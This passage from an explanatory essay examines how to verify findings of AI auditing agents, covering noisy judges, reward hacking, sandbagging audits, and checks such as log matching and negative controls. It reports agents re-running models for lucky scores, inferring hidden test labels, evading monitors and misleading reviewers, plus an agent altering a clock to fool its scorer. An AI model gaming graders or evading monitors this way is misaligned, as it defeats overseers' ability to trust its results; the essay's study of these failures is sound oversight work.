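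expected truth of the winner = expected score of the winner × variance of truth ÷ (variance of truth + variance of error)

If the error has four times the variance of the truth, the winning score rises to about 7.2 and the winner's true severity falls to about 1.4. A more erratic judge therefore picks winners that score higher but are less severe.

Selection still helps in both cases, since a finding picked at random would have an average severity of 0. Adding candidates also helps, but slowly. With equal variances, the winner's true severity averages about 1.1 with ten candidates and 2.3 with 1,000. The developer would be wrong to treat the winning score of 4.6 as the true severity. If the judge's errors are random and differ each time it reads a finding, scoring the winner again would give about 2.3 on average and expose the exaggeration. But if the judge misreads the same text the same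 way every time, the second score would also be 4.6.

Selection can fail almost completely if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the judge is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. If the errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, for example, the better-scoring of two findings has an expected severity of about 0.24, but the best-scoring of 1,000 has an expected severity of only about 0.006. Among 1,000 findings, the judge almost always overrates at least one by a huge amount, and that finding scores best regardless of its severity.

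Most judges use a fixed scale, which limits the size of each error, but mistakes can still make up most of the top scores. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 shows sabotage and gets the maximum score, but the judge also gives the maximum to one in 100 harmless transcripts. About ten of every eleven top-scoring transcripts will then be harmless. Someone who reads all the top-scoring transcripts will still find the sabotage much faster than by reading at random, but a report that counts them all as sabotage will make it look about eleven times as common as it is.

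Alignment research has the same problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe Claude agents that invent training methods to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in small models. They warn that the agents' best result is too high because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Their benchmarks had around 200 test examples on average. If 150 equally good methods with a true success rate of 50% were each tested on a fresh set of 200 examples, the luckiest would score about nine percentage points above its true rate. The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods were tested on the same examples and the score combined several benchmarks.

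Luck on that scale can't explain the agents' lead over the average human researcher. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on deception, averaged over several runs, while human proposals closed 20% on average. Luck could explain more of the agents' lead over the best human proposal, which their best method beat by only 20%. The human researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

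### Training against a judge

Selection chooses among outputs that an agent would have produced anyway, whereas reinforcement learning changes the agent. The agent tries many outputs, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely.

Transluce trains "investigator agents" in this way. They specialise in writing prompts that bring out a given behaviour in a target, whereas Anthropic's investigator in the Marks game does not. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the lab's work, Schwettmann explains that the researchers write a rubric for the behaviour and build the reward from it. An earlier paper, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, describes rewarding investigators for making the target more likely to produce the behaviour, along with efforts to keep their prompts diverse.

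Rare behaviours give the agent almost nothing to learn from. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), for example, studied behaviours that did not appear once in thousands of attempts. If every prompt scores zero, the agent cannot tell from the scores which ones nearly worked.

Transluce introduced the propensity bound in June 2025 to provide a smoother reward. A second model, called the proposal model, writes replies that show the behaviour. The investigator then earns credit for prompts that make the target more likely to give those replies, even if the target hasn't yet given one. Let J(y) be the judge's score for a reply y, between 0 and 1. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the target gives this reply to the prompt x, and q(y|x) the probability that the proposal model does. The target's expected score equals the average of J(y) × p(y|x) ÷ q(y|x) over the proposal model's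 replies, provided these cover every reply with a score above zero. Since the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a simplified version of the bound is

log(target's expected score) ≥ average of [log J(y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)]

The investigator's reward is the right-hand side. Suppose the proposal model always writes the same reply and the judge gives it a score of 1. The reward is then the logarithm of the target's probability of giving that reply. If a new prompt raises this probability from one in a million to one in 100,000, the reward rises by log 10, or about 2.3. A researcher who sampled 1,000 replies to each prompt would probably see no difference.

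The result is a lower bound, because the target may also show the behaviour in replies that the proposal model rarely or never writes. Importance sampling, a related method, also draws examples from another source and corrects for their probability. EleutherAI used it to look for early signs that a model was learning to exploit its reward. Early in training, the method underestimated the rate of exploits by orders of magnitude.

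3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that presents Transluce to job seekers, reports that the bound helped investigators find new faults in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The faults included encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Transluce wanted realistic prompts in natural language, which ruled out gibberish no user would type.

An investigator of this kind collects real replies from the target, so it doesn't need to invent evidence, but it can find replies that the judge misreads. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of over 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six open models, reports that automated search often exploits gaps in a rubric. For instance, the project's first judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation.

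Training can turn such a mistake into most of the agent's output. Suppose one prompt in 50 elicits the advice about ice, one in 1,000 elicits real encouragement of self-harm, and the judge gives both full marks. The agent will then elicit the advice about ice 20 times as often as the real encouragement. If training increases the probability of all successful prompts by the same factor until nearly every prompt succeeds, the advice about ice will make up about 95% of the successes.

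The propensity bound might even favour the mistake, because it rewards replies that the target gives readily, and a well-behaved target gives harmless advice more readily than harmful advice. This would fit Chowdhury and colleagues' observation that search exploits rubrics especially when a behaviour is hard to elicit, though they didn't test this explanation. None of this requires an intention to deceive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly argues that research agents can produce misleading safety assessments without deliberately sabotaging the work.

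Chowdhury and colleagues used human labels to repair their rubrics. Their judge, Gemma 4 31B, answered a series of yes/no questions about each transcript. In each round, a person read transcripts that the search had found and labelled whether they showed the behaviour. When the judge's verdict differed from the label, a language-model agent revised the rubric. They repeated this until the verdicts consistently matched the labels. They then sampled many replies from each target to estimate how often the behaviour occurred. The estimates ranged from 1% of replies to nearly all.

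These rounds should work well against false alarms, because people see the transcripts that exploited the rubric. They probably help less with missed problems, since people never see a harmful reply that the search doesn't find. Gemma 4 31B was also one of the six models under study, so it may have been a poor judge of faults it shares. The estimated rates apply only to the prompts in the catalogue, not to real use.

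A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy when agents are optimising for its verdicts. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that false passes, where the judge counts a failed attempt as a success, are the most harmful mistakes because they lead developers to select bad agents. A judge could agree with people on 99% of ordinary transcripts but be wrong about most of the transcripts that an agent has learned to produce to pass it.

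*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) measured how far a score can diverge from quality in a different task. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow instructions that a program can check, with a bonus for replies whose likelihood under a reference model fell within a set range. When they removed the lower limit of this range, the instruction score rose from 22.22 to 43.00, but a separate measure of quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16 and the replies shrank to less than a quarter of their original length. Removing only the upper limit made replies longer and more likely under the reference model, and quality still fell to 3.51. With both limits in place, both scores improved. A likelihood term can therefore help keep training under control, but the model can also exploit it.

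Training against an imperfect grader doesn't always produce bad results. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people grading them. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* disputes this and identifies several problems with the experiment. For example, about 35% of the programming prompts reached the model truncated. After the critics corrected some of the problems, training appeared to make the models much more accurate rather than more misleading. The original researchers replied that the flaws in their reward models were an intrinsic part of the experiment. Both sides may be partly right, because a grader that lacks relevant information can reward convincing errors, and the same training may work well once the grader has that information.

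### Exploiting the grader during a task

An agent can also exploit a grader without further training. The clearest examples come from agents that do alignment research, not from auditing agents.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open research problem, which was to train a strong "student" model using only the supervision of a weaker "teacher" model. They measured success by

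performance gap recovered = (student's performance − teacher's performance) ÷ (performance with correct labels − teacher's performance)

The researchers kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces. The agents could send their predictions to a remote interface as often as they liked, and it returned a score each time. They reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand over seven days.

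The agents also found shortcuts. On a set of maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding problems, they grouped solutions by the model that had written them and found which groups tended to be right. Neither shortcut involves learning from a weak teacher, so Wen and colleagues used a different dataset for the main experiment. The agents also cherry-picked random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the chance events in a training run. Anthropic adds that Claude has cheated by taking test labels from a remote interface.

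An agent can work out hidden labels if the interface returns an exact score. If it changes one true-or-false prediction and its score rises, the new answer must be correct. With 100 questions, an agent could learn every label in 101 submissions. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed cheating only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With more practical limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully and cheated in the same ways.

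A high score on one dataset didn't guarantee that a method would work on others or in practice. The best method carried over to the maths and coding problems, but another worked only on maths. When the researchers tried one of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to get a usable signal out of the larger model, so this result isn't evidence that the original gain came from cheating.

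In the later study by Chen and colleagues, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes each time, and compared results on a shared leaderboard. After each run, a monitor scanned the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every transcript the monitor flagged and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%.

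In 26 of these cases, the agent re-ran the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it created training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to evade the monitor, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases belong to more than one category. The categories do not include taking test labels, which Anthropic already knew about. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

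An agent that re-runs a model can choose which score to report. Re-running isn't dishonest in itself, and an average of all the scores would be more accurate than a single score, but reporting only the best one is misleading.

The true rate of cheating could be higher or lower than 2.4%, because a model flagged the cases and the model that confirmed them also powered the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

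Neither study tested auditing agents, so the figure is not an estimate for them either. An auditing agent that could see its judge's scores could do similar things, such as repeating a conversation until the judge rates it as alarming or describing an ordinary reply in the rubric's words. Agents have cheated in other fields. The podcaster Robert Wiblin quotes METR, which tests AI agents, as saying that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Transluce examined real coding sessions and found severe "monitor evasion", where an agent weakens monitoring or review without permission, in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.0% of its own.

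### Hidden and changing graders

Developers can hide part of the grader from the agent. Chen and colleagues told their agents which benchmarks would determine the score, but never showed them the test examples. For each fault, they also kept another benchmark secret and stored it under a separate user account that the agents couldn't read. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten faults.

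This is good evidence that the methods did more than exploit the known benchmarks, but it is stronger for some faults than for others. For prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a document or tool result hijack a model, the held-out benchmark required the target to use tools, unlike the benchmarks the agents had optimised for. The evidence is weaker for power seeking, because the held-out benchmark used different games from the same collection as the known one, and a shortcut that worked in all of those games could have raised both scores.

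A held-out grader also loses its independence once developers start choosing by its scores. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen ones with Petri, which they had not used to make the choice. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged these audits, so a blind spot common to Claude models could have affected both the agents' work and its evaluation.

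In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with Petri as the grader. The best of more than 50 attempts reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. They rejected attempts that made the model more aware of being in a test or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Even so, only a different test could show whether the model also behaves better outside the kinds of scenarios Petri uses.

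Optimisation can also do damage where the checks are loose. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but with only 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to be significant. All ten reported methods passed this check, although the score for following instructions fell in every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times.

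An agent gains less from exploiting one grader when there are several, especially if a high score on one can't make up for failure on another. Chen and colleagues combined their benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 60%, but its geometric mean is zero. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the results didn't generalise.

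The researchers also required each agent to describe its method before training, and did not let it edit the description once the results were in. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the description matched the code. Before it starts probing, an auditing agent could likewise write down which replies would count against its hypothesis, which would make it harder to reinterpret them later. This wouldn't stop it from running the same test many times and reporting the best result, unless the record included every attempt.

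Developers can also rotate the criteria. In September 2026 Scale Labs reported that a model can earn rising scores from its training judge while the true quality of its work declines, and that "rubric dropout" mitigates the problem. The name comes from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training, so the method presumably leaves out random criteria, which would keep an agent from relying on any one of them. But if the score is a simple sum, leaving out half of the criteria at random halves the average reward for both honest work and gaming the rubric, so an agent may still gain by gaming it. Rotation also can't correct a weakness that all the criteria share. If they all depend on the agent's own write-up, one convincing invented quotation could satisfy every version of the rubric.

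## Checks against records, reruns and known answers

A judge model may miss an invented quotation, but a program can expose it in milliseconds by searching for it in the target's actual replies. Checking whether real replies support the agent's conclusion takes longer. To learn how far they can trust the agent in general, developers need to test it on targets whose faults they already know. The checks below run roughly from the least to the most resource-intensive.

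### Matching quotations to the log

Checking quotations requires the report and a log of every message the target received and sent. The log should come from the software that carries the messages, because an agent that keeps its own notes can copy an invented reply into them. The agent states which message each quotation comes from, and a program compares the quotation with that message. Developers have to decide how the program treats curly quotation marks and omitted words, or it will reject genuine quotations.

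A quotation can also be real but attached to the wrong test, like most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in research agents' papers. A simple search would not catch either error. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Actions with Receipts*. Their software stores each claim in an agent's answer with the passage it cites, the version of the source and the steps that led to the answer. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of these change.

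The researchers made 1,280 forgeries by swapping in a valid part from elsewhere, and the software detected 1,275 of them. Most of the improvement came from joining the parts. The check detected 18% of the swapped claims when the citation and log were valid but separate, 23% when they shared a run number, and 99% when everything was joined.

A matching record doesn't show that the evidence supports the claim. Hu and colleagues tampered with 16 valid records in nine ways each, and the checking software rejected all 144 altered records. But it accepted all 16 misleading claims that borrowed enough words from their source. The researchers expected this because their rule for support required only half of a claim's words to appear in the cited passage. In a separate test, a stricter rule that looked for conflicts between claim and passage still accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims.

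An auditing agent could easily pass an exact-match check with a misleading quotation. For example, if the target wrote "It would be wrong to call this a strong plan", the agent could accurately quote "a strong plan". Printing the whole message beside the quotation would help a reader notice the missing context. The check also depends entirely on an honest and complete recorder, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

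### Matching claimed actions to execution records

Many claims in a report contain no quotation. For example, "The effect disappeared when the investor was a friend of the user" describes a test, and a program can check whether the agent ran it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, which issues a signed receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results and a few key facts. The model can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the signing key.

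Basu tested the system on 1,200 answers with inserted errors and 600 clean ones. It detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. A simple lookup should catch every invented call, so the misses probably come from the step that picks claims out of the text. Real errors may be subtler than the inserted ones.

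The system also caught 82.3% of inferences that the answer presented as facts, but this partly depends on the model labelling its own inferences honestly. An auditing agent that describes the target as "evasive", for example, would have to label that as its interpretation. Basu notes that receipts don't expose bad reasoning and may miss a subtly misleading paraphrase.

Failed calls need their own entries in the record, because without them a reader can't easily tell whether a test found nothing or never ran. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) proposes receipts that distinguish a call the software rejected before running it from a call that ran and failed. Neither kind of call produces evidence about the audit's target, so the agent shouldn't count the missing replies as good behaviour.

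Records of tool calls are a poor guide to whether an agent checked a result without using a tool. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. In one run it returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6. An automatic detector recorded no check because it only looked for repeated calls. An agent stuck in a loop, however, repeats its calls and can look careful. Agreement between the automatic "verified" labels and human reviewers was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A missing record is therefore strong evidence against an agent's claim that it ran a test, but weak evidence against a claim that it considered a possibility.

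### Rerunning the cited prompt

If the reply is real, the next step is to send the target the same prompt many more times, because a single rerun proves little. Adeniji and colleagues found that one model's answers switched between correct and incorrect across identical reruns on 8% of questions, even at temperature 0, which should remove most of the randomness.

If the target gives a bad reply to a certain prompt 15% of the time, there is about a 20% chance (0.85^10) that ten reruns will all miss the behaviour, and less than a 1% chance that 30 will. If the bad reply doesn't recur in 60 reruns, its true rate on that prompt is probably below 5%.

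Reruns are good at exposing rare accidents that an agent has presented as habits of the model it audited. In an audit of 2,000 conversations, an accident with a chance of one in 1,000 will turn up about twice, and an agent looking for alarming replies will probably select it. However, a fault such as sabotage could matter a lot even if it occurred only once in 1,000 conversations, so if the reply doesn't recur, the reader should lower the estimate of its frequency but not necessarily dismiss the finding.

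The result can depend on where the rerun starts. Restarting from the user's last message keeps everything the target said before, including any earlier mistake that led to the bad reply. Restarting from the first message tests whether the target gets into that situation again, but the conversation may go differently, so the agent's later messages may no longer make sense. Doing both and reporting the results separately would be sensible.

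Unfinished runs also need a separate count. In a pilot by Adeniji and colleagues, the model nemotron-3-ultra solved 20 of 30 problems and hit a step limit on the other ten. Its accuracy is 67% if those ten count as wrong and 100% if they are excluded. An audit has the same problem if the target's replies time out. Outside auditors may also be unable to recreate the original conditions. In their larger test, Adeniji and colleagues had to run Claude Sonnet 5 at its default temperature because the service they used no longer let them set it.

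Rerunning a prompt can't reveal that the prompt is flawed. If the agent asked a leading question, the target may give the same answer every time, and the finding will look more reliable.

### Fresh prompts

To test the claim apart from the agent's wording, a person or another model can write new prompts after seeing only the claim. If the claim is "the target praises weak business plans when users have invested their savings in them", they might write 50 different weak plans, each in one version that mentions the savings and one that doesn't. If only the original plan gets undeserved praise, the agent drew too broad a conclusion.

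A writer who sees the original prompt may copy the feature that caused the reply, such as a hint about the expected answer. Some indirect evidence for this comes from Anthropic's evaluation agent, which sometimes received an example prompt that elicited the behaviour it had to test for. The example made the agent's results worse, according to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes, which have the same title as Anthropic's post, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The notes don't explain why, though the agent may have stayed too close to the example. Nobody seems to have tested whether writers who haven't seen the original prompt catch more false findings in audit reports.

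Fresh prompts can also make a true finding look false. If the target praises bad plans only when users mention a particular bank, and the claim doesn't mention the bank, a new set of prompts will probably miss the behaviour. When the original prompt keeps producing the behaviour but fresh ones don't, the agent should change one feature of the original prompt at a time to find what triggers the behaviour, then narrow the claim to match.

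### Negative controls

All of these tests could give the same result on a model without the alleged fault. Many chatbots are somewhat too kind about business plans, so excessive praise from one model is stronger evidence of a fault if another model gives less praise in response to the same prompts.

Anthropic's evaluation agent had to distinguish models with a given behaviour from models without it, and its tests did so in 88% of runs. The models with the behaviour got it from instructions in their system prompts, not from special training. Boyer reports that the agent succeeded on seven of the ten behaviours and failed on self-promotion, hardcoding test cases and research sandbagging (deliberately doing research tasks badly).

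The agent must sometimes have succeeded on these three difficult behaviours. If the runs were spread evenly over the ten behaviours and every run on the other seven succeeded, about 60% of the runs on these three must have succeeded too. Boyer lists several weaknesses in the agent's plans, including small samples, unrealistic prompts and variations that added no information. With such plans, the agent could easily miss hardcoding, for example, which appears only on problems that the target can't solve.

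The 88% doesn't measure what share of an auditing agent's findings are true, because a researcher told the agent what to look for. The control also differed from the target only in its instructions. For a real model, developers would probably have to use its predecessor or a competitor's model as the control, and those differ from it in many other ways and may share the fault.

A badly matched control can create a false finding. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) describes an example from an early version of its own study. The researchers had concluded that detectors of malicious instructions raised two to three times as many false alarms when harmless text arrived in a tool's output instead of a user's message. But the harmless text consisted of user questions, which look out of place in a tool's output. When the researchers repeated the test with 120 passages that naturally occur there,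 the conclusion no longer held, although a smaller shift in the detectors' scores remained.

Grouping runs afterwards can mislead in a similar way. In Adeniji and colleagues' experiment, every calculator call had the same chance of returning a wrong result, so agents that were already struggling and made many calls received more wrong results. An auditor who compared runs with and without wrong results would have blamed the calculator for some of the agents' own difficulties. It is safer to run the same questions with and without the suspected cause.

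One control model may also be too few. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a "blue team" looked for models that were hiding their abilities. The team tried various system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, because it expected a sandbagging model to improve more than an honest one when a prompt disrupted the sandbagging. But seemingly random prompts improved some honest models as much or more. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so comparing a suspect with the team's only trusted model was misleading.

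### Changing the target

With access to a target's internals, researchers can test a claim about what causes its behaviour. Suppose an auditing agent claims that the target flatters users because it represents them as wealthy. Researchers could suppress that representation and see whether the flattery declines. They would also need to suppress an unrelated representation by the same amount, in case any disturbance makes the target less flattering. Finally, they would need to check that the target can still hold a normal conversation.

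Measuring a model's internal activity takes fewer resources than changing it, but the results are less conclusive. Taylor and colleagues' blue team used probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish a model's activity when it pretends to be honest from when it pretends to be dishonest. The probes gave high scores to one of the sandbagging models, Cedar, on many tasks. They also reacted to double negatives, which the red team had trained an honest model, Baobab, to overuse. The scores for another honest model, Maple, looked high compared with a small set of ordinary chats, but the difference disappeared when a later analysis used a larger and more varied set.

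In a second phase, the blue team could train the models. It repeatedly trained a model on one correct solution to a test question. A model that can't do the task should learn little from one example, but a model that is hiding the ability may start using it. Cedar's scores rose so much that the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger. Later analysis found that the same training would have raised the score of the other sandbagging model, Oak, by about 35 percentage points on the hacking task where it sandbagged.

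Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and so did the trusted reference model on one set of reasoning tasks. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and the example contained a winning sequence of moves. The size of a gain also didn't reliably show how much a model had been holding back. A secret trigger that turned off Oak's sandbagging showed that it had been hiding only about 13 points of ability.

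An intervention may create the evidence it is supposed to reveal, as honesty steering did in AuditBench, so it also needs a negative control. Developers of closed models rarely give outsiders the access that such tests require.

### Known faults mixed in blind

The checks so far test one finding at a time. Developers can measure how often an auditor raises false alarms or misses a fault by mixing clean models and models with implanted behaviours into its work without saying which are which. Marks and colleagues gave their human teams a single model with a hidden objective, so their game couldn't measure false alarms. Taylor and colleagues used five models, three of them honest, and the red team tried to make the honest ones look suspicious.

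In the first phase, the blue team judged only one of the five models correctly after up to 160 hours of work. It suspected all three honest models with more than 90% confidence and recommended Cedar as the only model safe to deploy. In the second phase, with up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it judged two of the five correctly. It caught Cedar and stopped suspecting Maple, but lost confidence in its correct suspicion of Oak, which it hadn't had time to train on the hacking task.

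One of the suspects, Yew, was a copy of the trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected the unknown models to be more capable than the reference, so they found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. If the team had read both models' transcripts mixed together with the names removed, they would probably have found it hard to tell the models apart. The same precaution could protect an auditing agent whose instructions lead it to expect a fault.

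The blue team also used language-model agents to analyse transcripts. One agent accused Baobab of sandbagging on the science questions, even though Baobab scored 49.9% and the reference model scored 30%. The agent said the score's closeness to 50% suggested "possible calibration to appear neither suspiciously weak nor strong", but an agent could interpret almost any score this way. It also cited impossible arithmetic in Baobab's answers. Models that aren't sandbagging make such mistakes too, so the agent overclaimed when it inferred a motive from them.

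The game was probably harder than most real audits because the red team designed the models to defeat the blue team. The rules may also have inflated the blue team's confidence, since a clear win required at least 90% confidence that a sandbagging model was sandbagging. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team raised no false alarms about three honest models. Treutlein and colleagues' blind test with saboteur models also went better than this game.

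None of these games can provide a reliable false-alarm rate. If an auditor examines three clean models without a false alarm, its true rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence, the auditor would have to clear 59 clean models without a mistake. An auditing agent can easily repeat an audit, but 59 runs on one clean model show only how often it raises a false alarm on that model.

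The auditor must also be unable to recognise the test. Boyer notes that Anthropic's red-teaming agent sometimes discovered an implanted behaviour by obtaining the target's system prompt, which described it. A supposedly clean model may also have a real fault, and a correct report of that fault would be wrongly scored as a false alarm.

### When real problems are rare

Even a fairly accurate auditor will produce mostly false findings if real problems are rare. The calculation needs three quantities, the share of candidate problems that are real, the auditor's recall and its false-alarm rate:

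precision = (share real × recall) ÷ (share real × recall + share not real × false-alarm rate)

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 candidate problems, of which 20 (2%) are real. With 90% recall, it reports 18 of the 20. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it also reports 49 of the 980 that aren't real. Only 18 of its 67 findings, or about 27%, are true.

These accuracy figures are realistic for language models that read finished transcripts. METR tested such monitors on MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of the runs with reward hacking and 78% of those with sandbagging. If 2% of transcripts were real cases, about 26% of the reward-hacking flags and 24% of the sandbagging flags would be correct. METR chose 5% because its staff could review roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation.

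MALT doesn't show how well auditing agents perform, since the monitors didn't question the models. The sandbagging examples were also largely artificial. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from Claude's reasoning. Such cases are often obvious, and METR warns that real sandbagging may leave no sign in a transcript. Newer monitors may do better than GPT-5, the best one METR tested.

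Some of the cheating that was missed was obvious. In one run, an agent was asked to speed up a program but instead changed the clock so that its scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with timers. Searching the code for changes to the clock would have shown that this was false. An audit report could contain the same kind of false reassurance.

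Measuring the false-alarm rate requires carefully labelled clean examples. METR estimates that about 6% of the transcripts it presumed benign but didn't review by hand have wrong labels. If all the mislabelled transcripts contain misbehaviour, a perfect monitor would appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 6% on the unreviewed set. METR therefore used only reviewed transcripts for its results.

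A second check can improve precision a great deal if its errors are independent of the original audit's. A recheck with the same accuracy and independent errors would confirm about 16.2 of the 18 true findings and 2.5 of the 49 false ones. Precision would rise from 27% to about 87%, although the audit would then catch only 81% of the real problems. If the recheck repeated all the original errors, precision would stay at 27%. If it confirmed the same 16.2 true findings but half of the false ones, precision would rise only to about 40%.

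A recheck's independence from the first check matters as much as its accuracy, just as independence matters when developers pool many runs. Fresh prompts, a clean control and a different judge make the recheck less likely to repeat the first check's errors, but only a test on cases with known answers can show how often both checks make the same errors.

The table compares the checks by the errors they can catch. Entries marked "Reasoned" rest on reasoning alone. The others draw on the experiments above or on earlier tests of agents and models, few of which measured errors in real audits.

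| Check | Fabricated findings | Overclaimed findings | Fixation | Goodharting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations against the log | Catches altered or misplaced quotations | Misses misleading use of real text | Misses it (reasoned) | Catches only invented quotations (reasoned) |
| Claimed actions against records | Catches most invented tool calls and counts | Catches some inferences presented as facts | Shows which tests never ran (reasoned) | Exposes repeated attempts if the record is complete (reasoned) |
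| Reruns of the cited prompt | Casts doubt on replies that never recur (reasoned) | Catches rare accidents presented as habits | Misses it (reasoned) | Catches lucky results, but not a judge's consistent errors (reasoned) |
| Fresh prompts | Catches false claims, but not invented evidence for true ones (reasoned) | Catches claims that are too broad (reasoned) | Helps if the prompts also test rival explanations (reasoned) | Catches prompts that work only in one wording (reasoned) |
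| Negative control | Misses invented evidence (reasoned) | Catches effects that also occur in clean models | Catches a familiar diagnosis that fits any model (reasoned) | Catches judge errors that also occur with clean models (reasoned) |
| Changing the target | Misses invented evidence (reasoned) | Tests claimed causes, with some false alarms | Can refute a favoured cause (reasoned) | Helps little if the same judge scores the result (reasoned) |
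| Known faults mixed in blind | Measures it only if someone also checks the evidence (reasoned) | Measures false alarms | Measures missed faults, but not why the auditor missed them | Reveals it if the implanted faults are new to the agent's developers (reasoned) |

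## Review by a second model and by people

Even if every quotation matches the log and every reply can be reproduced, a second model, a person, or both still need to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A second model can read thousands of transcripts quickly but may make the same mistakes as the auditing agent. A person probably shares fewer of the agent's blind spots but has time to read only a small part of the material.

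### What a second model can check

A reviewing model that sees only the report can look for contradictions and leaps of logic, such as a conclusion about all users drawn from tests with one kind of user. It can't tell a real reply from a plausible invented one or notice that the agent left out a failed test.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) measured how much the missing records matter. The researchers studied two automated machine-learning research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only the flattering measures, and reporting only the best of many attempts. They also found undisclosed changes to the data. In one run, Agent Laboratory created synthetic data, according to its log, to speed up training or prototyping. The finished paper didn't mention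 this, so a reviewer who had only the paper couldn't have known.

The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide whether a project had a given fault, using 200 cases for each fault, half of them faulty. With the paper alone, the model caught 47.0% of the faulty cases and wrongly flagged 44.3% of the sound ones, barely better than chance. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 30.0%. When the fault was reporting only the best attempt, the share of faulty cases it caught rose from 32% to 67% with the logs and code, while false alarms hardly changed. The discarded attempts may appear only in the logs, which would explain the improvement.

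A reviewer that wrongly objects to 30% of sound work isn't much use by itself. If one finding in ten had the fault it was looking for, only about 23% of the reviewer's objections would be correct. The test was fairly easy in some respects, since the prompt told the model which fault to look for and the researchers inserted some of the faults by hand. A newer model would presumably do better, but it still couldn't check records it didn't have.

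A second model with the raw logs can check whether a quoted reply means what the auditing agent claims, and whether the agent ignored replies that count against its conclusion. Programs are better at matching quotations and tool calls against the logs, so the reviewing model can concentrate on questions of meaning. But even complete logs may not show why the target behaved as it did, and they contain nothing about tests the agent never ran.

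### Errors that models share

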